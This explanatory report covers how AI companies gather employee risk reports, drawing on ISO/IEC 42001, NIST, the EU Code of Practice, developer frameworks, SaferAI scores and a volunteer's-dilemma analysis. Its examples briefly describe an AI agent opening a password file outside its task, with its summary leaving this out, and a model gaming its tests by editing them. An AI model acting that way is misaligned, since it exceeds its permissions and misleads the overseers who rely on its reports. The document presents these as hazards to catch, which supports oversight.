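# How AI companies use employee reports to find and manage risks

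## What an employee risk report is and where it fits in a company

An employee risk report is an employee's record of a hazard, a near miss or a concern, whether or not anyone broke a rule. Airlines and hospitals have collected such reports for decades. Some AI companies now ask all their employees for them, not only safety staff. The report goes into the company's management system, where someone is supposed to read it, judge how much it matters and act on it.

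The case for asking every employee is that bad news does not reliably reach senior managers. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that people several levels below senior management create and observe risk, while managers at each level have incentives to pass on good results. Senior managers may therefore receive only a small fraction of what they need to know. This argument is based on how organisations work in general, not on measurements inside AI companies.

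### Management systems

A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records that an organisation uses to set objectives, meet them and correct problems. Companies use these systems for areas such as quality, information security and workplace safety, usually in a repeating cycle. The company first decides what it wants to achieve, what could go wrong and what it will do about that. It then carries out the plan and checks the results through measurement, internal audits and a review by top management. If the results fall short, it corrects the cause, and it uses what it learned in the next round of planning.

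ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard titled *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), defines a corrective action as one that removes the cause of a "nonconformity", or failure to meet a requirement, and prevents it from happening again. Fixing only the case that somebody noticed does not count. An employee risk report can start much earlier, before there is any requirement to violate.

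An AI management system applies the same cycle to developing, providing or using AI. ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause structure with the other management system standards, so a company that already has a management system for information security can extend it to cover AI. AI has a separate standard because AI systems can make decisions automatically in ways that people struggle to explain, their behaviour is shaped by data instead of rules written by programmers, and some keep changing while in use. The company must therefore assess AI risks and also carry out an AI system impact assessment, a documented study of the effects on individuals, groups and societies. It must list the controls it has adopted and justify each inclusion or omission. One of the standard's controls covers how staff report concerns.

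Two things limit what an outsider can infer from a company's conformity with the standard. ISO/IEC deliberately avoided specific guidance on management processes, so two conforming companies may handle the same report very differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also points out that existing AI standards mainly address narrow systems, which do one kind of task. Most of the drafting took place before general-purpose models arrived.

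### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks through software tools with little supervision) to fix a failing test in one code repository. The agent fixes it, but the engineer later sees in the log that it also opened files in another team's folder, including one that holds passwords to a customer database. The agent did nothing else with the files, and nobody had written a rule against opening that folder.

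A hazard is a condition or behaviour that could lead to harm. The engineer has found a hazardous condition, permissions wide enough to reach the folder, and a hazardous behaviour, an agent that looks around beyond its task. The US aviation rules, in eCFR's *§ 5.3 Definitions*, define a hazard only as "a condition or an object" that could foreseeably contribute to an accident. For AI it makes sense to add behaviour, because an agent can be dangerous even when every setting is exactly as its operators intended.

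A risk is a possible harm, judged by its likelihood and severity. In this example, one risk is that an agent copies a customer password to a place where strangers can read it. A hazard differs from a risk because the same hazard can lead to several risks. An agent with such wide access might also delete the files. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk much more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty", which can include good outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues contrast that with the older product-safety definition, the probability and severity of harm, and prefer the safety definition for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. It also suits employee risk reports better, because employees file them to warn about possible harm.

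A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. It would clearly be a near miss if the agent had pasted a password into a public bug report and a filter had blocked the post. It is arguable whether opening the file counts as one, but the engineer should not have to decide that before reporting it, because hazards can be reported too. An incident is an event that did cause harm, as it would have if the post had gone out and a stranger had used the password to log in to the database.

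Some official definitions of a near miss are narrower. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way for makers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a *serious* incident could have happened. A company that recorded only near misses that serious would leave out most of what its engineers see.

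The company's standing list of known risks is its risk register. For each risk it holds a score, an owner, a treatment and a status. The risk owner is the named person accountable for what the company does about that risk; in the example this might be the head of the team that runs the agent tools. Campos and colleagues suggest a fuller entry, with these parts:

- the level of risk before and after safeguards
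- measurable signs that the risk is rising (here, perhaps, how often agents open files outside their task)
- measurable signs that the safeguards work (the share of agents confined to their own folders)
- the level of the first at which the company must reach a given level of the second
- an action plan with dates, people and resources

They want every employee to have access to the register, so that anyone can look up where a risk stands.

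An employee risk report is one person's account of something they saw, while an entry in the risk register is the company's judgement about a whole class of such things. Twenty reports may contribute to a single entry, and many reports will lead to no new entry.

### Risk reports, incident reports and whistleblowing

People often use "reporting" for three different acts, one of which is the routine risk report. The engineer who logs the stray file reads is making this kind of report. She isn't accusing anyone, and her report usually goes to whoever can narrow the permissions.

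| | Who makes it | About what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine risk report | Any member of staff | A hazard, near miss or concern, with or without a broken rule | The company's reporting system, and through it the risk owner |
| Incident report | Staff who discover or handle the event; in serious cases, the company itself | Harm that has happened, or that the company suspects | The internal team handling the incident; in serious cases, a regulator |
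| Whistleblowing | A current or former member of staff | Wrongdoing or danger | A protected channel: a designated officer, the board or an outside authority |

Companies that sign the European Commission's Code agree to send a first report to the EU's AI Office within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The reports must cover the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any connected patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. Near-miss data is hard to supply if nobody recorded the near misses when they happened. According to the Code's recitals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the reason for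 keeping records in advance is that information about what led up to a serious incident may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time the company becomes aware of it.

Whistleblowing is for cases where employees can't use or trust the ordinary route, often because the person who would receive the report is part of the problem. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), let staff anonymously notify its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy, of possible breaches of that policy. It also promised that staff could report the officer's conduct to members of the board. Because a channel like this is for reporting noncompliance, the engineer with the odd log, who has no breach to allege, might reasonably conclude that it was not meant for her.

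In the same evaluation, Anthropic's framework scored 90 per cent for speak-up culture, for its commitments to anonymous reporting and non-retaliation, but 50 per cent for risk culture more broadly, where the evaluators found cybersecurity training and wanted more detail on anything beyond it. These scores are for published text and don't measure what employees do.

The same issue can also move from one category to another. If the engineer's report were closed three times without anyone changing the permissions, and she then wrote to a regulator about the same facts, she would be whistleblowing.

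### Central risk assessment, and who answers for a risk

Most of what AI companies publish about managing severe risks describes central risk assessment rather than employee reports. In central risk assessment, a dedicated team identifies and scores risks using set categories, tests and thresholds. The main tool is the model evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer system. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company has committed to stronger safeguards. Developers set out these commitments in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Campos and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company must reach a specified level of security if its model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. That level is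 chosen to keep the yearly chance of very large economic damage under 1 per cent.

These checks would probably miss the problem with the engineer's agent, because it came from one company's folder permissions, which a hacking benchmark does not examine. Campos and colleagues also recommend open-ended red teaming, in which experts probe a model without preset categories, and that would catch some unexpected problems. They still expect staff to discover new safety problems by chance, and this is one reason they give for AI developers to have anonymous reporting.

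Someone has to be responsible for each risk, however it comes to light. The usual scheme, common in banking and aviation, is the three lines model, which separates owning a risk, challenging the owner, and auditing the whole arrangement. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes who would fill each role in an AI company. The first line owns the risks and runs from the leaders of individual research projects or products up to the executives in charge of research or product development. The second line, typically under a chief risk officer, supports the owners with expertise and questions their decisions. The third line, internal audit, gives the board an independent view of whether the other two are doing their jobs.

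Schuett found no sign in 2022 that the big technology companies or the AI labs had adopted the model. The Code has since brought a very similar one to the AI industry. Its signatories assign oversight of risk to a board committee or similar body, ownership of risk to executives who run the business, and assurance to an auditor or equivalent. The executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also be responsible for the research or product work that creates the risk.

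The boundary between owning and challenging is less clear in practice. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Statements of Position* (2026) include a revised version of the model, published in July, in which the second line provides expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, objects that this now describes half the company. An information security team seems to belong to both the first and second lines, because it designs and runs its own controls while also challenging other people's. The same is true of an AI safety team that builds a model's safeguards and then judges whether they are good enough.

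There is also little evidence that the scheme reduces harm. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in which 75 per cent said their organisation followed it, but he found no high-quality study of whether it keeps risks at an acceptable level. He considers its popularity weak evidence for it and its failure to prevent past scandals weak evidence against it.

One of the criticisms he collects is that the people who challenge may see only what the owners choose to show them, and may not realise it. A report from an engineer gives them a second source, provided that the system sends it to them as well as to the owner. That condition is important in the example because the head of agent tools would have to live with the slower, more restricted agents that a fix might bring. Auditors can use the reports too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors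 look past written policies and ask whether a company has a culture of actively looking for hidden weaknesses before they turn into incidents. A log of what staff reported and what happened next is about the most direct evidence of this that a company could offer.

### The path of a report

A report that works passes through seven stages. For the engineer they would look like this:

1. The company gives her a duty to report, and tells her what it covers and where to do it.
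2. She notices the stray file reads and recognises them as something to report. This is less automatic than it sounds, given that the test passed and nothing broke.
3. She logs what she saw: the task, the files, the time, the relevant part of the agent's record.
4. Someone sorts the report by urgency, credibility and subject (this first sorting is triage), scores the risk and links it to an owner.
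5. If the owner lacks the authority or the budget to fix the problem, or disputes that there is one, the report goes to someone with more power to act. This is escalation.
6. That person decides: narrow the permissions for every agent, stop using the agent for such work, or accept the risk and record why.
7. The engineer hears what the company decided and the reason for it, including when the decision was to change nothing.

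## How companies make reporting everyone's duty

An engineer whose AI agent reads another team's files will log it only if she thinks that is her job. A company can encourage such reports in two ways. It can provide a channel, such as a form or a named officer, and let staff decide when to use it. Or it can impose a duty, making it part of their job to record any hazard they see. The main AI standards and the published policies of large developers mostly provide channels, though a quick reader could mistake these for duties.

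The difference between a channel and a duty matters in a case like hers, where the test passed, no harm followed and nobody broke a rule. If the company only provides a channel, she has to decide whether a few stray file reads deserve someone's time, and she may not want to look fussy or make trouble for a colleague. A duty lets her log them because everyone has to. It also produces many trivial reports, and people can neglect it because everyone shares it.

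### The instruments that create a duty

The duty to report usually starts as a sentence in a company policy. A workable version might read: "Staff and contractors must log any hazard or near miss involving an AI system by the end of the next working day." Limiting the rule to safety staff would leave out engineers, and limiting it to policy breaches would leave out incidents such as stray file reads. Without the deadline, people would tend to wait until they were sure something was wrong. Replacing "must" with "are encouraged to" would make reporting optional.

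Including the duty to report in a code of conduct gives it some force, though it is unclear how much. Employees commonly sign the code when they join and can face discipline for breaking it. A company can discipline a manager who hid a known hazard, but it will rarely be able to show that an engineer noticed something odd and kept quiet. Punishing late reports would also give anyone who had missed the deadline a reason never to report at all. The code therefore probably encourages reporting more by making it normal than by threatening to punish silence.

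Job descriptions can make the duty to report specific. A code of conduct is the same for everyone, but an engineer's job description could include reading a sample of agent logs each week and recording anything outside the assigned task. This also gives her grounds to spend working time on it, which a general duty to report doesn't. People under deadline pressure tend to drop work that has no hours set aside for it.

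Employees also have to recognise hazards, and training is meant to teach them how. A few real cases in which somebody spotted a problem early, especially cases where the task had succeeded, would probably help them more than a course on the wording of the policy. A recruiter who uses an AI tool to sort applications needs different cases from an engineer who builds agents.

With interviews and surveys, the company goes to employees instead of waiting for them to report. If someone from the risk team asks the engineer whether an agent has surprised her lately, she will probably mention the file reads, even if she had never thought of filing a report. But interviews take up two people's time, happen only occasionally, and reach only the people on the list. They can't replace a duty to report, but they can show whether one is working. If interviewers keep hearing about hazards that nobody logged,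 staff either don't know about the duty or don't take it seriously.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Companies can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, so it is an obvious place to look for a duty on all staff to report. The 2023 wording is still current. CEN, the European standards body, adopted it without modification in March 2026, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) is also identical.

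Clause 7.3, on awareness, applies to all "persons doing work under the organization's control", including contractors. They must be aware of the company's AI policy, how they contribute to making the management system effective, and the implications of not conforming to its requirements. The clause requires only awareness, so the engineer could meet it even if she saw the stray file reads and logged nothing.

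Control A.3.3 requires the company to "define and put in place a process to report concerns" about its role with respect to an AI system, throughout the life of that system. The word "role" is a little awkward here, because elsewhere in the standard roles are things like AI provider, producer, customer or partner. The engineer could probably use the channel, since her company runs the agent and set its permissions, but the wording better fits a complaint about what the company is doing than a report of an odd log entry.

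The guidance on this control, B.3.3, lists eight functions that the channel should have:

- confidentiality, anonymity or both
- availability to employees and contractors, with promotion so that they know about it
- qualified people to run it
- powers for those people to investigate and resolve concerns
- ways to report and escalate to management in good time
- protection from reprisals, for those who investigate as well as those who report
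- reports that feed into the management system without breaking confidences
- a response within an appropriate time

This is a decent specification for a channel, but none of the eight functions requires anyone to report. The second comes closest to involving everyone, since it covers who can report. The guidance also refers companies to ISO 37002, the international guideline on whistleblowing, and lets them use their existing reporting mechanisms. A company could therefore meet the control by adding AI to the remit of its ethics hotline, which the engineer is unlikely to call about a permissions problem.

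Even the reporting channel is optional, because a company can leave out any control on Annex A's reference list if it records a justification, for example that its risk assessment found the control unnecessary. An auditor might well object if an AI developer argued that it needs no way for staff to raise concerns. But a company doesn't have to explain why it ignored any of the guidance in Annex B, so it could adopt A.3.3 and skip anonymity or a time limit without recording a reason.

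The standard requires a reporting channel, unless the company justifies leaving it out, but does not require every employee to log risks. It can still help enforce such a duty if the company adopts one. Suppose the company writes "all staff must log hazards" into its AI policy and makes it a requirement of the management system. Clause 7.3 then obliges everyone to know about it, and internal auditors must check whether the company meets its own requirements as well as those of the standard. If they find that half the engineering teams have never logged anything despite obvious hazards, that is a nonconformity, and the company must look for the cause and consider whether the same thing is happening elsewhere.

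The standard requires top management to review the system at planned intervals and lists what the review must cover, including trends in nonconformities, monitoring results and audit results. The list does not include staff concerns as a separate item. Unless the company chooses to count them as monitoring results, executives could complete every required review without learning how many reports came in or what they were about.

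### The NIST framework and the EU Code

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which divides the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern covers policies, roles and culture. An accompanying playbook suggests actions for each function. NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework and plans to update the playbook afterwards.

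Several of the suggestions would help a company draft a duty to report. Under Govern 2.1, the company would define risk management roles for positions "directly and indirectly related to AI systems", including product managers, designers and the people who buy AI systems from others. Under Govern 2.2, it would train staff and partners, with different courses for technical and oversight roles, and set out paths for escalating risk concerns. Its policies would also include a way for "internal AI personnel" to acknowledge and commit to their roles and responsibilities, which is similar to signing a code of conduct. If a role included reporting hazards, this step would make the duty a personal commitment. But "AI personnel" does not cover every employee, and the company would still decide what each role includes.

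NIST's Govern 4.2 comes closer to a duty to record risks. Its intended outcome is that teams keep a written record of the dangers and possible effects of any AI they build, test or use. Read on its own, this would cover the engineer's team, which uses an agent and has found a risk in it. But the suggested actions all concern impact assessments, which teams carry out at set points in a project, so it isn't clear where a team would record a hazard it finds between assessments.

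This part of the playbook mentions near misses once, in a list of questions a company can ask itself. The question is whether processes for "operator reporting of incidents and near-misses" are documented and available. Another question, under a different heading, is who will receive a concern that an AI system no longer meets the company's ethical framework, and whether that person has the authority to modify, limit or stop the system. Both are good questions, and many companies with reporting channels would struggle with the second. But a company that answered no to both would not be violating the playbook, because NIST offers all of it as suggestions.

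The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers how staff and managers behave as well as what procedures exist. Its Measure 8.3 is intended, in the European Commission's words, "to promote a healthy risk culture". According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, examples of a healthy culture include leaders who set the tone, and incentives and independence for staff that discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment. They also include internal reporting channels that people use and where reports get an appropriate response.

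The last example is more demanding than control A.3.3. A company with a well-designed form that nobody has filled in for a year could satisfy the ISO control, because it has a process for reporting concerns, but it would have trouble presenting that form as a sign of a healthy risk culture under the Code. This gives a company some reason to make reporting a duty, or at least to ask staff for reports, since an optional channel can easily stay empty. But a duty could lead staff to file token reports to satisfy their managers, so usage figures would have to be read alongside what the reports contained and what the company did about them.

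The Code has limited reach because it is voluntary and, according to the European Commission, its safety and security chapter concerns only a small number of providers. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, still considers that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and thinks it may shape expectations elsewhere. The risk-culture examples are only examples, so a signatory could point to other evidence of a healthy culture.

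### What developers have put in writing

NVIDIA writes the most about ordinary staff. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company embeds "risk-aware practices" in the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers, and supports them with ongoing training and open discussion of ethics. NVIDIA also reviews models with engineering teams and interviews them. Its stated reason is that formal evaluations produce numbers, while conversations bring out developers' intuitions and the early warning signs they have noticed. The company communicates regularly with employees to keep the right people informed as concerns emerge.

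NVIDIA requires engineering teams to document the risks of their own products. The company gives each model a risk level from 1 to 5, based on its intended use, its capabilities and how autonomously it operates. At the two lowest levels, the team documents its evaluation results. At level 3, it also documents its safeguards, and someone reviews them periodically. A level 4 model needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from a business unit leader, and a level 5 model needs approval from an independent committee. These requirements don't clearly cover an engineer who notices a problem in someone else's tool, as the engineer in the example did. At NVIDIA, the interview might be her best chance to report it.

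NVIDIA also keeps a repository of potential hazards to help teams think about their products. Simkin and colleagues give stakeholder consultation, market data and public databases of AI incidents as examples of its sources. NVIDIA may already use staff reports too. If not, they would be a natural addition because they would describe the company's own tools and settings.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, discusses employees in its section on incidents. It makes risk owners responsible for mitigating risks and watching for trouble. It also lists "employee escalation" as one of five channels through which the company may learn of "critical incidents or imminent threats". The other four are internal testing and red-teaming, automated monitoring, public comments on the X platform, and feedback from users and outside companies. The stray file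 reads would not meet the threshold for any of these channels. xAI says it considers the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 in its annual reviews and builds them into its benchmarks and safeguards, which test and control models rather than involve staff.

In its earlier framework, from August 2025, xAI said it might survey staff for their views on important future developments in AI, and it included whistleblower protections for people who reported noncompliance, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The 2026 framework contains neither, though xAI may still survey its staff. Surveys appear in a long list of research methods, alongside web searches and expert panels, but the list doesn't mention employees.

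The same evaluation quotes the other large developers' frameworks as they stood at the time. OpenAI had a whistleblowing policy, and its employees could ask for summaries of test results, which would at least let them compare what they had seen with what the safety team had found. The table shows the remaining wording alongside that of NVIDIA and xAI.

| Company and version | What it offers or asks of staff | What staff would report |
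|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, August 2025 | Risk-aware daily work, training, interviews with engineering teams, regular communication | Early warning signs and emerging concerns |
| xAI, June 2026 | Employee escalation | Critical incidents and imminent threats |
| G42, as assessed | Defined reporting channels, with an option of anonymity | Security incidents and compliance problems |
| Microsoft, as assessed | Existing channels for concerns, with anonymity and protection from retaliation | Concerns about the framework or how the company carries it out |
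| Anthropic, May 2025 (replaced in February 2026) | Anonymous notice to the Responsible Scaling Officer; mandatory security training | Possible breaches of its safety policy |

None of this wording obliges every employee to record the hazards they see. The Anthropic, G42 and Microsoft channels are mainly for people who think the company is failing to follow its own rules, which makes them closer to whistleblowing channels. NVIDIA's approach is better suited to hazards that break no rule, but it depends on the company asking the right engineers at the right time. Anthropic's mandatory training is the closest thing in the table to a universal obligation, but it was about information security.

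An internal code of conduct or handbook is the obvious place for an all-staff reporting duty, and a company could have one there without mentioning it in its published framework. California's SB 53 gives large developers a reason to leave the duty out of their frameworks, because it allows fines when they violate them. A company whose framework promised that all staff would log every hazard would break that promise almost immediately.

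### How SaferAI scored the wording

The evaluation quoted above is by SaferAI, a research organisation that has tried to quantify these differences. It assessed the 12 frameworks that developers had published to meet their commitments from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. The researchers turned the recommendations of Campos and colleagues into 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Risk culture and speaking up are two of the governance criteria.

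The researchers scored each company on each criterion, for a total of 780 scores. A criterion scored 0 per cent if the framework never mentioned it, 10 for a bare mention, 25 for partial treatment, 50 for moderate, 75 for substantial, and 90 or 100 for comprehensive or exemplary treatment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored all the governance criteria, then two others checked every score for sound reasoning and consistency across companies.

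SaferAI gave eight of the 12 companies 10 per cent or lower for risk culture. NVIDIA got the highest score, 75 per cent, for its daily practices, interviews with engineers and regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50 per cent, xAI partly for a possible staff survey that its framework no longer mentions. The companies did little better on "tone from the top", meaning the leadership's commitment to risk management. Anthropic, G42, xAI and Amazon each scored 50 per cent, mostly for general statements about taking risks seriously, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent.

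The scores for speaking up were more spread out. Anthropic and G42 scored 90 per cent, and Microsoft and xAI 75. OpenAI scored 25 because it had a whistleblowing policy but no commitment to non-retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also reports that eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or lower, which can't be right if five scored higher. The error doesn't affect the order at the top, and most of the companies did badly whether the number is seven or eight.

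G42's score is harder to understand. In the passages SaferAI quotes in its discussion, G42 promises to set up reporting channels, let employees report noncompliance anonymously and deal with reports promptly. Microsoft's quoted wording offers both anonymity and protection from retaliation, yet Microsoft scored 15 points lower. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. The detailed scoring may contain a good reason for the difference, and the researchers acknowledge that scores on these criteria involve judgement. Still, a 15-point gap between two such companies is too small to mean much.

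NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture but is not among the five companies listed in the discussion as scoring above 10 per cent on speaking up. Anthropic was strong on speaking up and middling on culture. No company in the study scored high on both. An employee reporting system needs both, because some hazards emerge only when somebody asks about them and others only when employees can bypass their managers. SaferAI's broader governance results suggest that this would be fairly easy to fix. A company that copied the best existing provision on every governance criterion would score 75 per cent, compared with a median of 20 per cent. The researchers suspect that the problem is a failure to adopt such practices, which have long existed in other industries.

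These scores are based on published commitments, so they can understate or overstate what a company does. A company with a strict reporting duty in an unpublished staff handbook would earn nothing for it. As an example of overstatement, SaferAI cites xAI, which committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public summary of a model's properties and test results). The researchers also point out that ambitious promises may be easier for companies that don't develop frontier models, because they face less pressure to carry them out. This is a reason to be cautious about NVIDIA's first place, since Simkin and colleagues write that the company was not developing frontier models at the time.

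An outside auditor could fairly easily check how reporting duties work in practice. The auditor would pick some employees at random from outside the safety team, ask them what they have to report and where, and look up how many had reported anything in the past year.

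## What employees notice and why they stay silent

Employees can report only what they notice, and that depends heavily on their jobs. The engineer in the earlier example found the stray file reads because she had a reason to open the agent's log, while her manager, who saw a passing test, had no reason to look at it. People outside the company see even less. The news outlet Transformer points out in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that staff may be the only ones who can tell whether a company carries out its voluntary safety checks. Some dangers could also arise from models that a company uses internally long before it releases them.

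Many hazards go unreported even after somebody has seen them. The best measurements, which come from hospitals, suggest that people usually stay silent because they don't realise they have seen anything reportable, not because they are afraid or lazy.

### What different jobs let people see

The table gives some hypothetical examples from an AI company.

| Job | What they might see first | Why others might miss it |
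|---|---|---|
| Training engineer | A model earns high scores by editing the tests instead of solving the tasks | Colleagues look at the final score |
| Evaluator | The team cuts a safety test short to meet a release date | The write-up gives only the result |
| Customer support | Several users describe the same bad medical advice in one week | Different people handle each complaint |
| Sales | A customer plans to use the model for something nobody tested | The plan comes up in a call and never reaches the contract |
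| Security | An agent's password works on systems it has no reason to touch | Nothing has broken, so there is no alarm |

Sometimes employees can recognize a hazard only by combining what they know. Suppose five users tell the support team that a chatbot encouraged them to stop taking their medication. A training engineer knows that her team recently changed the model to make it more agreeable. The complaints could be a coincidence and the change could be harmless, but anyone who saw both facts would want to investigate. For someone to see both, the support team and the engineer must record what they know in the same place.

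The support worker is probably less likely to report what she notices. She sees the complaints as a customer service problem, and may think "AI risk" is a matter for people with technical degrees. Sales staff have another reason to keep quiet, because a report could lose them the customer.

Unlike most employees, evaluators look for dangerous behaviour as their job, and the company's central risk assessment already receives their results. In an employee report, they can add details about how the testing went. An evaluator knows if the model had too few attempts at a task, or if a broken tool made it look less capable than it was.

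### What people still see when AI writes the code

Employees at AI companies increasingly supervise work that models do. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered by Infobae (October 2026) in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*. In the third quarter, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. They now direct and review code more, instead of writing it line by line.

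Suppose an engineer in 2024 read every line of code that went out under her name. With 45 times as much code now, she could read about 2 per cent of it in the same hours and at the same speed. Much of the extra code may be routine, and she can use other models to check it, but she will come across fewer problems by accident than someone who types each line herself.

Much of what she does read may be the agent's own account of its work. In the example, the agent could have truthfully reported fixing the failing test, and she would have learned nothing about the password file. So time set aside for reading logs matters more as agents do more of the work.

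Research is changing in the same way. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is uncertain, but the increase is large. A project that once had several people running experiments and discussing odd results may now have one supervisor, and if she misses something, there may be no other person to notice it.

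Automation has less effect on what employees see of each other. They can still notice that a manager has dropped a test to meet a deadline, or that someone changed a safety threshold after the results came in. These decisions may never appear in the code or logs. As models take over more of the technical work, employee reports may therefore cover less of what the models do but become more valuable as a source on how the company makes decisions.

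### Weighing up whether to report

Once the engineer has noticed the stray file reads, she has to decide whether reporting them is worth it. A simple way to describe the choice is that she reports if

value of a fix × chance that a report leads to one × chance that nobody else reports > cost of reporting.

Employees have to spend time writing a report and answering questions about it, and they risk looking fussy or annoying a colleague. These burdens are small for most reports, but people may have more dramatic cases in mind. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing a non-disparagement agreement and put about $2 million of equity at risk, 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns about AI. Logging a permissions problem is very different, but an employee who has heard the story may not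 distinguish the two so clearly.

The chance that somebody else will report is harder for an employee to judge, because it depends on what the other witnesses think she will do. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this problem as the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone in a group benefits if at least one member makes a sacrifice, and each would make it if necessary but would prefer that someone else did.

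### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose n employees have seen the same hazard. Each gains b if it is fixed, and anyone who reports it loses c, which is smaller than b. One report is enough to get it fixed. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) sets out the standard solution with b equal to 1, and it works the same way for any b.

An employee who reports gets b − c for certain. If she stays silent, she gets b when at least one of the others reports and nothing otherwise. Let v be the chance that any one employee reports. The chance that all n − 1 others stay silent is (1 − v)^(n−1), so an employee who stays silent gets b × [1 − (1 − v)^(n−1)] on average.

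In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, both choices must be worth the same. If reporting were worth more, everybody would report, and then each of them would do better to leave it to the rest. Setting the two values equal gives

(1 − v)^(n−1) = c/b, so 1 − v = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

Nobody reports if all n stay silent, which has a probability of (1 − v)^n, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

With a cost one fifth as large as the benefit, the results are:

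| Witnesses | Chance that each one reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

The expected number of reports stays at about 1.6 whether there are two witnesses, ten or a hundred, because each witness relies a little more on the others as their number grows.

Under the formula, staff are also more likely to stay silent if they doubt that reporting works. If they believe that only one report in four leads to a fix, and that a second report wouldn't improve the odds, the benefit they expect falls by three quarters. The burden of reporting is then 80 per cent of the expected benefit, and with ten witnesses there is a 78 per cent chance that nobody reports. If they think fewer than one report in five leads to a fix, even a sole witness stays silent. Cutting the original burden by three quarters, perhaps with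 a shorter form, reduces the chance of silence among ten witnesses from 17 per cent to about 4.

These numbers assume that every witness recognises the hazard, knows how many others have seen it, has the same amount to gain and lose, and decides without talking to anyone. In a company, the engineer can ask a colleague whether he has reported it. A second report can also be useful, because it shows the risk owner that the problem wasn't a one-off. The model also leaves out people who would report because they think it is the right thing to do.

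Assigning the duty to report to a particular person changes the result. The game has n equilibria besides the one above, and in each of them one person reports and the rest leave it to her. Guha notes that people who can't communicate have trouble settling on one of these, since they don't know who the volunteer should be. A company can decide for them, for example by making whoever gave the agent its task responsible for reporting anything odd in the log. That person then knows that nobody else will report it, which puts her in the first row of the table.

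A duty on all staff to report doesn't do this by itself, because the engineer can still hope that a colleague will report. To change that, the expected penalty for silence would have to exceed c, which isn't realistic when silence is so hard to prove. The duty can still lower c, but it would work better if the company also named someone to watch each log, customer account or test.

### What happens with real bystanders

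Experiments support part of the theory. In Darley and Latané (1968), *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, psychology students at New York University sat in separate rooms and discussed personal problems over an intercom. One speaker then seemed to have a seizure. All the other voices were recordings, so each student was the only real witness, but some believed that one or four others were also listening. They could not use the intercom to find out what those others were doing.

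| Others the student believed were listening | Students | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. When the experimenter came in after six minutes, many had trembling hands and asked if the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. Nobody who had failed to report within three minutes did so later. Students who believed that others were listening said this had not affected them, but the results show that it had. This is a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks employees why they kept quiet.

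The theory is weaker at explaining whether anybody reports at all, which matters most to a company. If five people each have a 31 per cent chance of reporting in time, and they decide independently, there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one will, almost the same as the 85 per cent for a lone witness. But help would come more slowly from the group. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a lone bystander had about a 50 per cent chance of having helped, while a group of five had no chance.

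Later experiments with larger groups contradict the formula more clearly. In several that Guha reviews, the chance that somebody volunteers rises towards certainty as the group grows, and in one, groups of more than nine always produced a volunteer. Guha's own explanation is that some people always volunteer because they assume nobody else will.

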